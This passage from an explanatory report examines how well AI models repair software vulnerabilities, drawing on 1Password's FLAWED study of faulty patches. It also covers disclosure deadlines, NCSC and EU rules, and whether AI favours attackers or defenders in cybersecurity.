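Automatic repair could shorten the second queue, the flaws that maintainers know about but have not fixed. Early results were modest. According to Meta (2025), Google pioneered the use of language models to repair crashes found by fuzzers and reported fixing 15% of the bugs in its own collection.

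By 2026, AI companies were selling or giving away tools for this work. Claude Security scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. OpenAI provides advanced models to important industries through its Project Daybreak programme, according to CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*.

Claude Security's users patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks, far more than open-source maintainers did. Anthropic has not said how many businesses took part, but companies that fix their own code have several advantages.

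If the makers of the library catalogue scan their own program, the finding may be read by the person who wrote the surname check. That person knows what the program is meant to do, so they can judge a logic error quickly. They don't have to explain the flaw to a stranger or agree on a publication date before fixing it. Their employer pays for the time and can postpone new features. If the program runs only on the company's own servers, the same team can also install the patch, perhaps that afternoon.

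Volunteers who maintain open-source components have to fit the work around a job. They can't see most of the programs that use their component, so they have a harder time knowing what a change might break, and they may have to copy the fix into several older versions. Having a model write the patch removes only one of these delays.

### How often AI-written patches work

The figure of 2,100 also counts patches whether or not an independent reviewer found them to be correct. The most detailed test of their quality is FLAWED, a study by the password-manager company 1Password. The name stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects", meaning changes that look like repairs but are faulty.

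The researchers chose six flaws in open-source programs, including Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Bressers (2026) interviews one of the researchers about the choice in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. Each flaw had to be serious enough for defenders to want a quick fix. It also had to be less than two months old, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the real patch in training. All six needed changes to several files, functions or paths through the code.

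GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches for every flaw, 20 for each combination of three working environments and nine sets of instructions, for a total of 6,480. Some instructions gave a wrong cause or recommended the wrong repair, as a careless report might. The researchers excluded 400 patches because the model appeared to have looked up the real fix, and classified the rest.

| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
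|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to exploit the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw exploitable and added a new one | 2.2% |

The first two rows come from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), and the breakdown of the failures comes from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*. About 54% of the patches failed on security. A maintainer should have rejected closer to three quarters, because a patch for the surname flaw that locks out members with long names is also unacceptable. CyberScoop gives a success rate of 47%, which probably counts patches that changed the program's behaviour as successes.

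The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean. Better information helped less than they might have hoped, as 31% of patches were clean with carefully checked guidance and 15% with wrong guidance. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. In one program, visitors' input could reach a component that would run it as code. Both models often filtered out certain characters instead of replacing the component with a restricted one, which was the sound repair. Such a filter stops the known attack but may not stop a different one.

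These results are much worse than the 81% to 84% that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved on the repair benchmark in Lbath and colleagues' survey. The flaws in FLAWED were deliberately hard, and success varied a lot between them, so the average is a poor guide to how models would handle a missing length check that needs one new line. The researchers also used default settings and cost limits, and 1Password acknowledges later criticism that these may have held the models back. CyberScoop points out that the study did not include stronger models such as Mythos Preview or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, memorised fixes may inflate scores on a benchmark of older flaws.

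An attempt cost only $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automatic checks. The larger cost is the time of the person who has to decide whether the patch is right. Suppose that a maintainer needs w hours to write a patch and r hours to review a model's patch, and that a share q of the model's patches are good. Reviewing the model's attempt first, then writing a patch by hand if it is bad, takes on average

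r + (1 − q) × w

This saves time only if r is less than q × w. When q is 26%, review has to take less than about a quarter of the time writing would take, and when q is 80%, less than four fifths. The calculation assumes that the maintainer spots every bad patch, which is optimistic because the difference between a good patch and a bad one can be subtle.

TechRadar quotes the researchers as saying that a patch no human has reviewed does more harm than good on average. Although nearly half the patches closed the flaw and under 5% added a new one, a bad patch can also lead a project to mark a flaw as fixed and stop working on it. Anthropic responded to the study by saying that checks should run the patched program, not just inspect the code, and that experts should still make the final decision. Tim Jarrett of the security company Veracode told CyberScoop that an automated tool other than the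 one that wrote the patch could check it first, so that people could concentrate on doubtful cases.

### Help for maintainers and shorter deadlines

Maintainers need help checking reports as much as fixing flaws. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process and triage reports. It has also promised to scan any open-source package it starts using.

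Clearing the backlog would probably not take an enormous sum. If one person needed a full working day to check, repair and document each of the 4,458 reported but unpatched flaws, the job would take 20 people about a year. At an assumed $200,000 per person, they would cost $4 million, compared with the $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing. It is harder to find people who know each project well enough to judge its flaws and repairs.

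Finders can save maintainers some work by including a fix in the report. FLAWED suggests this can backfire if the fix or the explanation is wrong, since models produced clean patches half as often with bad guidance as with good guidance. A maintainer who passes a mistaken report to a coding agent may get a worse patch than one who investigates from scratch. The curl team received one faulty patch from Anthropic's scanning service.

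Shorter disclosure deadlines also put pressure on maintainers. Project Zero and Anthropic are both moving from 90 days towards 30 because they expect others to find the same flaws sooner. This could bring patches forward by weeks if a team has spare engineers, but for an overloaded maintainer it may only increase the number of flaws that become public without a patch. The maintainer in the earlier example, who receives ten serious reports at once and can repair one every two weeks, would have six patches ready by a 90-day deadline but only two by a 30-day deadline with no extensions.

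Anthropic's promise to agree on a manageable pace with each project could prevent this, but the maintainer would need similar agreements with every other company and researcher sending reports.

The policies allow users different amounts of time to install a patch. If the number of unpatched users halves every 30 days, Anthropic's old 45-day wait before publishing full details left about 35% of them exposed, and the new 30-day wait will leave 50%. Project Zero no longer adds any wait. Under its 2028 rule, the details of a flaw patched on day 29 would come out a day later, when about 98% of users would still be exposed. Publishing that early does less harm if attackers can already work out the flaw from the patch, as Project Zero assumes, but it helps any attacker who can't.

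### Official advice and rules

Government agencies don't repair most of this software, so their advice mostly covers installing patches and limiting the damage from flaws that have no patch. In May, the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) attributed the coming surge in patches to technical debt, the problems that build up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* reports the agency's advice that organisations should start with systems that outsiders can reach and work inwards, switch on automatic updates where possible, and replace equipment that no longer receives patches.

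By December the advice was more urgent. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the day that AISI released the Zero Energy results. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British organisations' networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic standards. It did not regard the Zero Energy test as proof that AI could reliably defeat any well-defended organisation. It also warned that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

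The NCSC's first priority was to disconnect from the internet anything that doesn't need to be online. This can protect an organisation from flaws in all three queues, including those that nobody has found. If the library's staff can reach the page for editing loan records only from inside the building, an outsider can't directly attack a flaw in that page, whether or not a patch exists. The library can't disconnect everything, because members still need to log in from home. NCSC New Zealand gives similar advice and also tells organisations to assume that somebody will break in, so that they prepare to detect intruders and recover.

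Patching within hours also carries risks. Whitehouse quotes an August letter from the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. The chair warned that faster patching could cause operational problems if firms could not safely adapt their testing and recovery processes. The US outage that officials later attributed to hurried patching was this kind of failure.

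Some governments also set binding deadlines. In 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the flaws on its list of exploited vulnerabilities. By default, agencies had two weeks to fix recent flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* noted that possible new rules could make patching particularly burdensome in the US.

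From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

Both the US directive and the EU's reporting duty apply only after attackers have started to use a flaw. They can speed up the response to the most urgent cases but do little to reduce the backlog, since VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the flaws it had traced to Anthropic.

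### Whether attackers or defenders gain

Anthropic expects defenders to benefit more in the long run, because developers will be able to catch flaws before releasing software. It describes the present as a risky interim period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. David Chismon of the NCSC focuses less on the distant future than on what each side can safely automate now.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises the argument that Chismon made in September. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malicious program makes contact with the attacker, but a defender's agent often gets no such signal. An attacker can also try again after a failure, whereas a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was supposed to protect. A person therefore has to approve each important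 defensive action and answer for it.

Chismon does not rule out using AI for defence, and the NCSC suggests judging each use by its reach, impact, importance to the organisation, predictability and reversibility. By that standard, the library could let an agent summarise warnings about new threats, but should not yet let it disconnect the catalogue server on its own.

The evidence on patches supports Chismon's point about signals. Running an exploit shows whether it works, whereas half the patches in FLAWED looked like repairs but left a way in. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar experience at AISI, which used models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own research platform. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens. Having models read the source code was the easiest approach to start and produced the most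 reports of serious problems. It also took the most human time, because AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort the reports, and many of the problems turned out to be harmless or deliberate.

The same exercise also shows that defenders can benefit from an attacker's methods. AISI's engineers would probably have missed the five-step route in a routine review. They closed it, and the whole project spent less than £1,000 on tokens. They could let agents attack freely because the test copy contained no real data and served no real users. Software makers can test their own code the same way. Chismon's argument applies most strongly to organisations that must act on live systems, such as hospitals and government departments.

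Those organisations have mostly fared badly since September. In late November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, and Whittaker (2026), in *this week in security*, lists several more cases from the following days. The British prime minister confirmed that hackers had used AI tools against the government's welfare and pensions department. Canada said that AI-assisted attacks had hit its government network and that intruders had taken some citizens' data. These tools are noisy, though, which gives defenders with good monitoring a chance to respond.

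Large software makers have done better. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October release, over twice as many as in July. Whitehouse saw this as a sign that mature vendors and their customers were already benefiting. Customers benefit only after the fixes are installed, but automatic updates can install many of them.

Whether Anthropic's long-run prediction comes true depends on how quickly people create new flaws as well as how quickly they remove old ones. If developers add a flaws to a program each month, and a share r of the existing flaws disappears each month through repair, the number eventually settles at

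a / r

A program that gains 20 flaws a month and loses 5% of its existing ones each month would settle at 400 flaws. If better models raised the removal rate to 20%, the number would fall to 100. But if AI also helped the developers write four times as much code of the same quality, the number would return to 400. Anthropic is relying on models to reduce the number of new flaws by catching mistakes before release, but there is some reason to doubt that they will. CyberScoop reports that in Veracode's tests of 100 models, on average only about 56% of the code they wrote passed a security check, though the rate for GPT-5.5 was closer to 70%.

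The removal rate also varies between systems. It may rise sharply for a browser that updates itself overnight, but it stays at zero for an old device whose maker no longer issues patches, no matter how good the models become.
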